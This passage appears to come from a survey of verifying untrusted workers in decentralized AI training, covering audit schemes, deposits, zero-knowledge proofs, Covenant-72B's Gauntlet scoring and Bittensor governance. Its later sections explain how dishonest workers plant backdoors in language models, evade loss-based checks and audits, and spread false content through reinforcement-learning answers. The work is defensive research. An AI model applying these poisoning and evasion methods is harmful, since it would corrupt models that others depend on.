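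A committee member then has two versions of the checkpoint at the end of the interval, its own and the worker's. It computes a gradient at each one on the same batch and compares the two gradients entry by entry. Su and colleagues compare gradients because clipping and scaling can shrink the effect of cheating on the parameters.

To measure how much honest runs can differ, they repeated honest training on ten types of graphics processor, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They recorded the differences at many percentiles, from the smallest to the largest, and set the limits at three times these values. A worker passes only if its differences stay below the limit at every percentile. A single limit on the overall distance would be easier to evade, because an attacker could concentrate its changes in a few entries.

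In the intervals the committee checked, OVIG caught every form of cheating tested: dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing in 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision, and altering the input data. In a harder test, an attacker who knew OVIG's limits pushed the language model Qwen3-4B towards wrong answers as strongly as those limits allowed. The attack changed 86 of 100 chosen predictions with no check and none with OVIG. The older method Proof-of-Learning limits the distance between checkpoints, and a limit of this kind missed every attack when the intervals were 2,000 steps long.

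An attacker can still escape detection if nobody checks the interval it corrupts. A run of a million steps has 500 intervals of 2,000 steps, and a 5 per cent audit covers 25 of them. An attacker escapes this audit about 7 per cent of the time if it corrupts 50 intervals, and 95 per cent of the time if it corrupts only one. One interval may be enough, because in another of Su and colleagues' tests, with no verification, an attacker needed to tamper with only 100 steps to change a chosen prediction. Changing ten predictions lowered an image model's accuracy from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent, a drop that would be hard to notice in an ordinary evaluation.

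With a five-member committee and a 5 per cent audit, OVIG added 14.3 per cent to the computation. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage from about 100 terabytes to 50 gigabytes. But the job trained only 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters, and checkpoints of all 4 billion would be about 160 times larger.

OVIG also needs an honest majority on the committee, reveals the training data to the committee, and does not cover attacks on the optimizer's stored state. Limits calibrated in one setting may not suit another. Those calibrated on mathematics problems wrongly rejected 1.1 per cent of honest intervals when the worker trained on a different dataset.

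### When a deposit deters cheating

Because random audits miss most isolated cheats, OVIG requires each worker to put down a deposit, which it loses if it fails an audit. Suppose a cheat saves the worker c in computing costs and the audit catches it with probability p. If the worker escapes, it gains c, and if not, it loses its deposit S. Its expected gain is

(1 − p)c − pS

This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, if

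S > c(1 − p)/p

The deposit must be more than 19 times the saving if the chance of detection is 5 per cent, and more than 99 times if it is 1 per cent.

Su and colleagues use a slightly different calculation. A caught worker still keeps the saving c, because it never did the work, but it loses its payment R as well as its deposit S. Cheating is unprofitable if p(R + S) > c, or S > c/p − R. The two conditions are the same when the payment equals the saving. In their example job, the required deposit was about $2,436 for a 1 per cent audit, $493 for 5 per cent and $256 for 10 per cent.

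False alarms make deposits less effective, because honest workers risk losing them too. If an audit wrongly rejects an honest worker with probability q, the condition becomes S > c/(p − q) − R. When p is 1 per cent and q is 0.5 per cent, the payment and deposit together must be twice what they would be without false alarms. No deposit is large enough if q is as large as p.

Deposits also make it costly for workers who are caught to open new accounts, since each account needs its own deposit. But a deposit that deters free-riders may not deter someone who wants to corrupt the model. If the corrupted model is worth V to the attacker, the deposit must increase by V(1 − p)/p. At a detection rate p of 5 per cent, a backdoor worth $1 million would require an extra $19 million, which hardly any honest worker could afford.

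### Repeating work on private data

In federated learning, a committee may not see the data it would need to repeat a client's work. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with secure multi-party computation. The client splits each number into random-looking pieces and gives one piece to each committee machine. The machines compute on the pieces and reveal only whether the gradient passed, which keeps the data hidden from each of them.

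Each client commits to its training batches before the run and to each gradient before the random draw that decides which gradients to check. The committee's arithmetic differs from a graphics processor's, so exact matches are impossible, and OPFL uses calibrated limits like OVIG's. Calibrating on too few steps can make the limits far too strict. For BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, limits based on 20 steps rejected 32 per cent of honest reports when the texts were longer than those used for calibration. Limits based on 100 steps produced no false rejections in any setting tested.

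In the tests, OPFL rejected every reused, reversed or exaggerated gradient and stopped all the attacks designed to stay within its limits. On a small image network, similar attacks succeeded up to 99.5 per cent of the time against rules that only limit the size of an update. As with OVIG, these figures apply only to gradients that the committee checks.

The coordinator uses a round's gradients only after the committee has finished checking, so any cheating the committee catches never affects the model. Later updates don't have to be undone, but the whole round has to wait for the slow private computation. For 1,000 rounds with five clients and a network of only 61,700 parameters, checking every gradient would take about 1,920 seconds, and checking 1 per cent would take 19.5 seconds. Almost all of this hundredfold reduction comes from checking one gradient in a hundred. Su and colleagues estimate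 12,190 seconds for a zero-knowledge method, extrapolating from another team's measurements on different hardware.

A client that cheats repeatedly is much easier to deter than one that cheats once. If it skips 100 of its 1,000 rounds, a 1 per cent audit rate gives a 63 per cent chance of catching it. Allowing for false alarms and a safety margin, Su and colleagues calculate that a deposit of 1.76 times the saved cost is enough.

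### Checks inside the trainer's own machine

OVIG and OPFL both rely on outside committees. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the checker inside the trainer's computer. Many server processors can run a program in a secure enclave, which the machine's owner cannot read or alter and which can prove to outsiders what program it is running. An enclave could in principle do the whole training run, but for the language models tested, this took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long on an ordinary processor as on graphics processors.

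Ge and colleagues studied differentially private training, which limits how much the model can reveal about any single record. The trainer clips each example's gradient and adds random noise. The noise makes the model worse, so a company has a reason to leave it out and claim to have added it. In their design, the graphics processor computes and clips the gradients, while the enclave keeps the model, adds the noise and repeats a random share of the processor's work to check it. This took 4.4 to 14.9 per cent longer than unchecked private training.

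The enclave and the graphics processor round differently, so the enclave must also tolerate small errors, and a dishonest trainer could add one in every step. Ge and colleagues' enclave therefore keeps a running total of the differences it finds in the steps it checks, and rejects the run if the total grows too large. Baruch and colleagues exploited the same tolerance for small errors in robust aggregation.

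Their system is not designed to catch a trainer that cheats in fewer than about 50 steps, less than 1 per cent of each language-model run. In their tests, so few false steps barely improved the model and leaked no measurable private information. But they tested attackers who wanted a more accurate model, and OVIG's results suggest that an attacker with a narrower aim could do a lot with 50 steps.

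*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software meant to let researchers prove what data they trained a model on. The software runs alongside the training program and records a fingerprint of the parameters before and after every update. It makes the fingerprint by multiplying each parameter matrix by a fixed set of vectors and hashing the result. A trainer can't change just a few parameters between updates undetected, because any change that leaves the fingerprint intact has to involve many parameters.

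The software also picks about 1 per cent of the updates at random and repeats them exactly on the trainer's own hardware, so differences between machines don't matter. If 100 updates are false, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is picked, and if 500 are false, the chance is below 1 per cent. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19 per cent longer and needed at most 11 per cent more memory. The finished record lets others check whether a given text was among the training data.

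This record depends on a small program that signs it on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the trainer cannot copy or imitate it. That may be enough for a research leaderboard, but a trainer with money at stake would have a strong reason to break the disguise. They also describe a version that uses cryptographic proofs instead of the disguised program, but it would be slower.

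### Proofs instead of replay

A zero-knowledge proof is a short mathematical certificate that a program ran correctly. Anyone can check it quickly without repeating the computation or seeing the private data. It requires no honest worker, committee or deposit, but producing it takes a lot of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image network. Proving a million steps one after another would take about 28 years.

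Proving something about the finished model takes much less computation, and the survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) treats it as a separate category. In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the trainer commits to the model's parameters, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves what loss the model reaches on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and this time would not depend on how long training had lasted. But the proof does not show how the trainer produced the model. A backdoor would go undetected unless the auditor's texts happened to include its trigger.

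In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose proving that random samples of the training computation were done correctly. Earlier systems convert a model to exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the graphics processor performed. This proposal would check the processor's actual 16-bit and 32-bit operations.

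The trainer would publish hashes of intermediate results during training. An auditor would later choose a step and random entries from its results, and the trainer would rerun the step and prove that those entries were correct. If at least 1 per cent of the entries were wrong, the chance that a sample of 4,605 would miss them all is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the trainer's costs would rise by 2 to 10 per cent, not counting the proofs, and that a working prototype would take about three years. They list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass for a network with at least a million parameters, and they say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

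Their design still needs exactly reproducible arithmetic, but only on one kind of hardware. This adds much less overhead than RepOps, slowing the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 processors by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. The auditor would also need a trusted device on the network between the machines, and the design doesn't yet cover training spread over several datacenters. It would therefore suit a government inspecting one company's cluster better than a project run on strangers' computers.

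### Correct work on bad data

Repeating a computation shows whether a worker followed its instructions, but not whether the instructions or the data were good. If someone plants harmful text in the training data, every honest worker that receives it computes the same harmful gradient, and all their hashes match.

In OPFL's tests, the committee caught clients that changed the labels on their examples because those clients had already committed to the correct labels. A client that commits to false labels from the start and then computes honestly would pass every check. Su and colleagues exclude this case and suggest combining OPFL with robust aggregation. In Verde and OVIG, the worker can't supply false data this way because it doesn't choose the data, but someone whose web page ends up in the training collection can.

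Replay also cannot measure how useful a gradient is. A worker that correctly processes a batch of spam passes the same test as one that correctly processes a good textbook, even though the gradient from the spam may not improve the model.

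## Covenant-72B and paying for updates that lower the loss

A coordinator can test whether an update is useful by applying it to the model and measuring whether the loss falls. Gauntlet, the scoring system behind Covenant-72B, works this way and pays workers according to the result. In their 2025 paper on Gauntlet, Lidin and colleagues contrast it with protocols like Verde, which accept only the exact computation the client prescribed. Under Gauntlet, a worker may process extra data or tune its own settings, and it earns more if its update is better.

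Covenant AI, the company that organised the run, used Gauntlet to train the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

### One round of the run

Every worker started a round with the same parameters and had 20 minutes to take 30 local training steps on its own text. It then computed and compressed its pseudo-gradient. To compress a matrix, the worker divided it into blocks of 4,096 entries and kept only the 64 largest in each block. It stored each in 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position. A block therefore took 896 bits instead of 131,072 (at 32 bits per entry), which gives the 146-fold reduction. The worker also used error feedback.

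Each worker uploaded its report to public storage at Cloudflare, a commercial hosting company. A validator then scored the reports and published a list of at most 20 to use. Validators put down tokens as a deposit and face penalties for faulty or dishonest scoring. Every worker downloaded and averaged the listed reports, then subtracted the result from its parameters. The validator also posted its scores on the blockchain, where they determined how many tokens each worker received.

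Lidin and colleagues report that everything outside the 20-minute window took 70 seconds on average, so the processors spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. INTELLECT-1 needed 8.3 minutes per exchange for a model a seventh of the size. But the 70 seconds don't fit the connection speeds given for each worker, 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, uploading one 2-gigabyte report would take about 145 seconds, and downloading 20 of them would take more than ten minutes. The times would roughly fit if each of a worker's eight processors had that much bandwidth, but the total would be far more than a typical home connection provides.

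### Scoring an update

The validator measures the current model's loss on a random sample of text D, applies a small part of one worker's update u, and measures the loss again. The score is the difference:

score = loss(w, D) − loss(w − cu, D)

The factor c is smaller than the step size used in training, because one worker's update is noisier than the average of many. When the validator took larger steps, scores were more often negative and the workers' rankings became inconsistent.

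Take again the model that predicts y as w times x, with w = 1 and the single example x = 2, y = 6. Its loss is 16 and its gradient is −16. With c = 0.05, four possible reports would score as follows:

| Report | New w | New loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 (correct) | 1.8 | 5.76 | 10.24 |
| 0 (no work) | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 16 (reversed) | 0.2 | 31.36 | −15.36 |
| −320 (20 times too long) | 17 | 784 | −768 |

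The last report points the right way, but it is so long that the model overshoots.

This test takes far less computation than replay. In 30 steps, a Covenant-72B worker processed about 11.8 million tokens, which takes about 71 million operations per parameter. If the validator measured the loss four times, on 100,000 tokens each time, it would do about 1 per cent of the worker's computation, because it would process far fewer tokens and wouldn't need to compute a gradient. Rounding differences between machines barely affect the loss, so they don't interfere with the test.

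### Lucky rounds, copied reports and outdated models

A worker that does the same thing every round can get very different scores, even in consecutive rounds. The workers' ranking within a round is more reliable than their scores. The validator therefore scores a random group of workers each round and ranks them. It enters the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games that resembles chess ratings, so one lucky round raises a worker's rating only a little.

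A free-rider could copy another worker's report from the public storage and submit it as its own before the deadline, or one party could register several accounts and submit the same report from each. Gauntlet therefore assigns each worker its own text and tests whether the worker trained on it. The validator measures how much the worker's update lowers the loss on the assigned text and on random text. If the loss falls from 2.400 to 2.390 on the assigned text but only to 2.393 on the random text, the larger fall suggests that the worker trained on its assigned text, so the validator records +1. If the fall on the assigned text is not larger, the validator records −1.

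The validator keeps a running average μ of these results:

μ ← aμ + (1 − a)(±1)

An honest worker's μ rises towards 1. With a = 0.9, it reaches 0.65 after ten passes in a row. A copied report has no special connection to the copier's assigned text, so it passes about half the time and μ stays near zero. The worker's final score is μ times its skill rating, so a copier earns little even if the copied report is good.

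The test records only which fall in loss was larger, so a free-rider might pass by copying another worker's report and adding the result of a short training run on its own text. Lidin and colleagues did not simulate this kind of cheating. In Covenant-72B, two workers' assigned texts could also overlap, and the more they overlap, the harder it is to tell the workers' updates apart.

Other checks take little enough computation for the validator to run them on many workers. It penalises a worker whose report is missing, early, late or in the wrong format. Each worker also sends two parameter values from every matrix or vector in its copy of the model. The validator averages their distances from its own values and divides by the step size. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, every update moved each parameter up or down by exactly one step size, so the result was roughly the number of updates by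 which the worker's model was out of sync. A worker failed if the result exceeded three. Each failure in these checks multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut it to 24 per cent of its earlier value.

### How scores become payments

To set the payments, the validator subtracts the lowest score from every worker's score, squares the results and divides the reward in proportion to the squares. Squaring is meant to discourage people from splitting their hardware among many accounts. For example, if each graphics processor contributes 1 point to a worker's score after the subtraction, ten processors registered as one worker have a squared score of 100, while ten workers with one processor each have a total of 10.

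If scores grow only with the square root of computing power, both arrangements earn the same and the advantage disappears. In a simulation, a worker that processed 800,000 tokens a round clearly outranked one that processed 400,000, but this does not show how quickly ratings rise with computing power. Scores also affect payment and influence over the model differently. The highest-scoring workers get equal weight in the average, and the others get none.

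### One outsized update

Because a plain average gives no protection against a very large vector, the workers first adjust the length of every report. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, they divided each report by its own length, so every report had length 1. In Covenant-72B, they scaled the reports relative to the median length. Lidin and colleagues describe the newer rule only in words, and the simplest reading is that every report ends up with the median length.

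Suppose five workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −50. The plain average is −9.16. Scaling every report to the median length of 1.1 gives four reports of 1.1 and one of −1.1, which average 0.66. If the rule only shortened reports longer than the median, the average would be 0.6. In both versions the model moves in the right direction, but not as far as the honest workers' average of 1.05 would move it.

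Scaling doesn't change a report's direction, so it doesn't stop workers who collude on a direction. It also wouldn't stop the small coordinated shifts that Baruch and colleagues used, because reports with those shifts have ordinary lengths.

The loss score cannot always replace the rescaling. In the smaller run, the validator reduced each update to its signs before scoring it, so multiplying an update by a thousand would not have changed its score. The workers also kept only the signs of the final average, so one outsized update could not have lengthened the model's step, but without the rescaling it could have determined the step's direction.

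### The earlier 1.2-billion-parameter run

Gauntlet's first large test ran for 20,000 rounds and was open to anyone. In each round, the workers averaged the reports from the 15 with the highest scores, but the validators could measure the loss for only five workers. At least ten of the 15 reports therefore entered the model because of their senders' past scores and the checks that need little computation. A worker could earn a good rating and then send one damaging report. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that such a report may do harm before the sender's score falls, and that Gauntlet may miss some malicious behaviour altogether.

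They observed that rescaling greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine workers, but they give no figures. They also don't count the workers who copied reports or registered twice, the two kinds of cheating they designed the assigned-text test to catch. Their simulations covered a worker with extra data and a worker whose model was three rounds behind, neither of whom was trying to cheat. Gauntlet's rating distinguished both from an ordinary worker.

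The finished model did about as well as one trained centrally with the same number of steps. Both models scored 51.0 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short descriptions. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, the finished model scored 71.4 per cent and the central model 71.9 per cent. The comparison is loose because the workers may have processed from 100 to 200 billion tokens, while the central run used 120 billion.

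In the first half of the run, the loss fell faster than in the central run. Lidin and colleagues suggest that workers either processed more data or tuned their settings for immediate gains. More data would help the model, but settings that lower the loss fastest in one round may not produce the best model after thousands of rounds.

### Who took part in Covenant-72B

On average, 24.4 workers submitted reports in each round, and 16.9 of those reports entered the model. The validator left out the other 31 per cent or so, but not always because it suspected cheating. Each round had only 20 places, so on average at least 4.4 reports a round would have been excluded even if every report had been good. The organisers wanted slightly more workers than places so that they could quickly replace any who dropped out. Lidin and colleagues also list failed checks, poor reports and suspected copying as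 reasons for exclusion, but don't give the number of reports excluded for each.

The Covenant-72B team estimates that at least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. The team counted account numbers on the blockchain, so the true number may be higher, because accounts can change hands, or lower, because one owner can hold several accounts.

Unlike Gorbunov and colleagues in their tests of BTARD, the organisers did not plant known attackers among the workers, so nobody knows what share of bad reports Gauntlet caught or how often it rejected good ones. The model's success could mean that the checks worked or that nobody mounted a serious attack. The requirement for eight B200 processors also kept the group small, so the run provides little evidence about how well Gauntlet would work with thousands of home computers.

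### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in conventional datacenters, K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the ARC tests contain school science questions, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to.

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
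| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

Covenant-72B outscored LLaMA-2-70B on two of the seven tests in the full comparison and K2 on three. It was trained on less text than either LLaMA-2-70B (2 trillion tokens) or K2 (1.4 trillion).

Covenant-72B gained its lead on MMLU at the end of training. For the last 14 billion tokens, the workers switched from ordinary web pages to a selected mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. MMLU accuracy rose from 62.5 to 67.1 per cent, while HellaSwag accuracy fell from 81.4 to 80.6. The scores make it unlikely that bad updates caused severe general damage, but they don't isolate the effect of using untrusted workers, because the three models also differ in data and training methods.

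### Dependence on the validator

Anyone could join as a worker, but all the workers depended on one validator. In Gauntlet, the validator with the largest deposit publishes the list of selected reports and stores the copies of the model that newcomers start from. Lidin and colleagues chose this for simplicity and expect that later versions could divide these tasks. Honest workers have to follow the validator's list even if it is wrong, because otherwise their models diverge from the other workers' models and their scores drop.

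This dependence caused trouble during the 72-billion-parameter run. Covenant AI's progress report, *Checkpoint-One*, explains that the model's size made the validator unstable. The validator sometimes ran out of memory, for example, and such failures could put workers out of sync. Covenant AI also revised the reward rules during the run and gave workers less time to compute when it noticed that they had become faster. It could only estimate how many tokens they had processed, because workers send pseudo-gradients and can change their own code.

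Adding validators doesn't guarantee more independent checks. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes validators who copy other validators' public scores instead of evaluating the workers themselves. Bittensor's remedy is to have validators commit to their scores in hidden form and reveal them later.

### After March 2026

Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder who had helped write the Gauntlet paper, of keeping control over a supposedly decentralized network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Dare's claim that Steeves had suspended the flow of new tokens to Covenant's projects and retired their infrastructure without the company's agreement. Steeves's first public replies did not address the accusations. Bittensor's token fell 15 per cent within two hours.

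Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor Decentralization Theatre, Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%* adds that a new website published what it called leaked documents the same day. The site claimed that 38 of the network's 41 upgrades since 2023 came from infrastructure Steeves controlled. If Dare's account is accurate, one person could cut off the payments Gauntlet relies on, whatever scores the validator posted.

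Covenant AI said it would continue decentralized training elsewhere. Some people connected with its training platform moved to another computing network, Pylon, according to *OAPN #3*, a newsletter from OpenAgents, the project behind Pylon. Bittensor remained active, and BrandingBuzz.Agency counted more than 70 of its project teams at the September conference.

Steeves relaunched Covenant's former part of the network as Teutonic four days after the company left, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*. Teutonic still rewards a lower loss, but its participants no longer combine their gradients. In its first contest, which ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026, each participant took the best current model, trained it alone by any method, and submitted the whole model as a challenger. An evaluator ran both models on the same text, and the challenger won only if a statistical test put its average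 improvement in loss above 0.0015.

This design removes several of Gauntlet's problems. A copy of the current model cannot win because it shows no improvement, and no worker can corrupt an average because the design doesn't compute one. But participants can no longer combine their computing power, because each must train the entire model alone. Challengers won 203 of 2,163 contests, so more than nine in ten attempts contributed nothing to the model.

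Steeves had promised a model with a trillion parameters, but the contest produced one with 8.6 billion, according to its model card, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. It scored 75.3 per cent on MMLU, compared with 67.1 for Covenant-72B, which is more than eight times as large. The card does not identify the training data or rule out that the data included the test questions, so part of this lead may come from memorised answers.

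## Updates that train a hidden behaviour

A worker can lower the loss, earn its full reward under a system like Gauntlet, and still plant a backdoor in the model. It does this by training partly on ordinary text and partly on examples that teach the model to misbehave when a chosen trigger appears. Its update also improves the model in general, so the organisers see the loss fall as expected.

### Why ordinary measurements miss a rare trigger

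Suppose a language model's average loss is 2.4 and the trigger appears in one input in 100,000. If the backdoor raises the loss on that input to 12.4, the average rises by 0.0001. If the update would otherwise lower the average loss by 0.01, the backdoor reduces its score by 1 per cent. A validator would seldom detect this, because a random sample of 1,000 inputs has only a 1 per cent chance of containing the trigger. If the attacker picks a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text, the average doesn't change.

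Measuring distances between reports doesn't help much either. If a worker in Covenant-72B replaced two of the 192 sequences in a batch with poisoned ones, the other 190 would still contribute honest gradients. The ordinary differences between honest reports would usually hide the error, as with the small shifts of Baruch and colleagues.

Searching the training data for planted examples also has a limit, because backdoors look the same as natural features of the data unless the defender knows something about how the data should be structured, as Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. For example, a model may learn to associate a watermark with horses if most photographs with that watermark show horses. An attacker who stamps a mark on pictures of horses creates the same pattern.

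### Letting honest updates overwrite the backdoor

Neural networks tend to lose what later training doesn't reinforce, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this can protect a model against backdoors. The paper uses *absorption* to mean the fading of a backdoor as honest updates accumulate.

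In one delegated training setup, the coordinator picks one worker at random for each step. The worker trains on that step's batch and returns the new parameters. The coordinator does not average results from several workers, so a dishonest worker controls the whole step and can swap in a poisoned batch. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. The backdoor counts as working while this rate is at least 50 per cent.

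In their experiments with an image network, two poisoned steps in a row were enough to install the backdoor, and it survived 27 honest steps. The coordinator therefore needs 28 honest steps in a row to remove it. The model assumes that any poisoned step in between restores the backdoor to full strength, so the count starts again. If δ is the share of dishonest workers and q = 1 − δ, the average wait for 28 honest steps in a row is

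(1 − q²⁸)/(δq²⁸)

This is about 181 steps when a tenth of the workers are dishonest, and about 537 million when half are.

Once the backdoor has faded, its success rate is only just below the threshold, and one more poisoned step revives it. In the attacker's best case, honest steps do no further damage to the backdoor, and the attacker waits 1/δ steps on average. In its worst case, a single honest step wipes out all partial progress, and the wait is 1/δ². Dividing the time the backdoor works by the length of the whole cycle gives the share of training during which it works:

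| Dishonest workers | Attacker's worst case | Attacker's best case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 25% |
| 10% | 64% | 95% |
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Absorption alone is therefore a weak defence unless dishonest workers are very rare. The attacker does best with a backdoor that takes few steps to install and many to remove, as this one did.

### Adding audits and penalties

Seddik and colleagues therefore combine absorption with random audits. If a worker fails an audit, the coordinator rejects its update and reduces its weight, which determines how often the coordinator picks it. If half of the workers are dishonest, auditing a tenth of the steps and catching 90 per cent of the poisoned ones among them only lowers the chance that a step is successfully poisoned from 50 to 45.5 per cent. The penalties matter more because, if dishonest workers keep attacking and getting caught, their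 combined weight shrinks towards zero, and so does the probability that the backdoor works.

The researchers tested this by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 100 simulated workers. A small patch of pixels was the trigger, and it made the network classify dogs as birds. They averaged the results over ten runs:

| Setting | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Single-worker baseline | 99.80% | 79.65% |
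| Half dishonest, no audits | 99.52% | 80.09% |
| Half dishonest, 10% of steps audited | 7.20% | 80.06% |

Accuracy on ordinary images was almost the same whether the backdoor worked nearly every time or hardly ever, so an organiser monitoring only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor. The audits added 2.76 per cent to the running time.

However, Seddik and colleagues simulated the audits, using the 90 per cent detection rate from their earlier work on a checking method that takes 30 per cent as long as the step it checks. The experiment shows what an auditor with that detection rate would achieve, but it doesn't test whether the auditor can recognise poisoned steps.

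The success rate of 7.20 per cent also seems too low for the published penalty rule. Over 10,000 steps, the coordinator would audit about 1,000 and catch at most about 450 poisoned ones, or nine for each of the 50 dishonest workers. Each catch cuts a worker's weight by 20 per cent, so nine catches leave the worker with 13 per cent of its original weight. The coordinator would then still pick a dishonest worker about 12 per cent of the time. By the paper's formulas, this would keep the backdoor working at least 70 per cent of the time. The simulation may have used a harsher penalty than the one described.

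Like BTARD, the defence is vulnerable to an attack in the last few steps, so attackers must not know when training will end. Seddik and colleagues argue that the coordinator can keep the schedule secret, but this is harder in an open run. Covenant-72B switched to a selected mixture of text about 70 rounds before the end, so any attacker would have known that the end was near. Finishing with trusted workers would take only 28 steps for the image network, but nobody knows how many steps a large language model would need.

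Attackers must also be unable to replace a penalised account with a new one, which is hard to guarantee in a permissionless system. Most large runs average many reports in every round. If every round includes a dishonest worker, the model never gets an uninterrupted series of honest updates, although averaging reduces each poisoned report's influence.

### Whether language models forget backdoors

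Honest updates change parameters to reduce the loss on ordinary text. If the trigger never appears in that text, the loss does not directly penalize the backdoor, which fades only if those updates happen to change the parameters it depends on. It is therefore hard to predict from results on a small image network how long a backdoor will last in a large model.

Seddik and colleagues cite a study by Souly and others as evidence both that backdoors in language models fade under further clean training and that very few poisoned examples are enough to install one. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) similarly found that a small, constant number of poisoned examples installed a backdoor in the filters that Anthropic trains to recognise harmful requests and answers, regardless of the size of the training set. If clean examples simply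 diluted poisoned ones, larger training sets would have required more poisoned examples.

Other work shows that backdoors can survive later safety training. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker in pipeline parallelism who controlled one intermediate group of layers but neither the data nor the rest of the model. The attacker still planted a backdoor in the whole model, and the attack worked in 60 per cent of cases after the finished model underwent safety training. They describe this as the first backdoor attack on pipeline parallelism. Checking the training data would not reveal such an attack, which matters for systems like Pluralis-8B.

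Backdoors can also spread to participants who train only on clean data. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that jointly adapt a language model without a coordinator. Each trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and exchanges it with its neighbours. One dishonest participant made the others' models refuse any prompt that contained a secret trigger, even though the others kept training only on clean data. The researchers propose a defence, CHORUS, in which every participant checks its neighbours' adapters before combining them, so that one participant may catch a backdoor that another misses.

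The evidence so far doesn't support relying on honest updates alone to remove a backdoor from a language model. But it comes from attacks on fine-tuning or other training after pretraining, which leaves less time for honest updates to remove the backdoor. They are more likely to succeed in a long pretraining run with few dishonest workers, especially if the attackers stop early. *FedGraph* (2026) describes the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning of language models as underexplored, and there is even less evidence about pretraining with untrusted workers.

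### Teaching bad habits through written answers

In some decentralized systems, workers exchange text instead of gradients. Text takes up far less bandwidth. Exchanging text suits reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from its better attempts. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method, models write several answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 for a correct final result and 0 otherwise. Each worker then trains its own model on all the workers' answers.

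The training signal for an answer is its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three of the 12 answers in a group are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes every word of a correct answer more likely, including words unrelated to solving the problem. An attacker can therefore add unwanted material to a correct answer, and honest workers computing correct gradients will train the model to reproduce it.

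In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2026) tested this on mathematics and coding problems. They planted an irrelevant phrase, a false sum (2 + 2 = 5) or an unnecessary call to outside software. The phrase needed no trigger, but the false sum affected only problems that involved adding or multiplying 2 and 2. Performance on other problems hardly changed. Some attacks reached a 100 per cent success rate within 50 rounds. When a quarter of the workers were dishonest, the planted phrase spread to nearly all the honest models' answers within 20 rounds, according to Gensyn's blog post about the research, also titled *Hail to the Thief*.

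The attack rarely succeeded when one answer in 12 contained the phrase, but with three in 12 it succeeded every time within 20 rounds. It also works better early in training, when honest models get most answers wrong and a correct poisoned answer scores higher than most of the others. If all 12 answers are correct, none has an advantage and the models learn nothing from them.

Krum and similar rules compare vectors, so they don't apply to text. Rejecting answers with unusually high rewards would also discard the rare good answers from which a weak model learns most. The first version of the paper, *Hail to the Thief* (2025), instead tested two checks on the text itself. If all workers have the same model, each can check whether that model could plausibly have produced every word of an answer. If their models differ, each can ask a separate language model to judge whether the answer is correct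 and free of suspicious material, and give rejected answers no reward. The two checks caught the following shares of poisoned answers:

| Check | Planted phrase | False sum |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 100% | 21.5% |
| Judge model | 91.7% | 95.2% |

The probability check missed most of the false sums because a model may assign some probability to 5 after "2 + 2 =". Workers could instead repeat the generation exactly, using a published random seed and reproducible arithmetic like that of RepOps, but the researchers didn't implement this.

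The judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, worked well against both attacks. If a quarter of the answers contain the phrase and the judge misses 8.3 per cent of them, only about 2 per cent of all answers contain the phrase and are still rewarded, far below the level at which the attack succeeded. But the judge also made honest learning less efficient. Each worker has to run it on every incoming answer, and it must already be good at the task, which limits its use for training a model to do something that no existing model does well.

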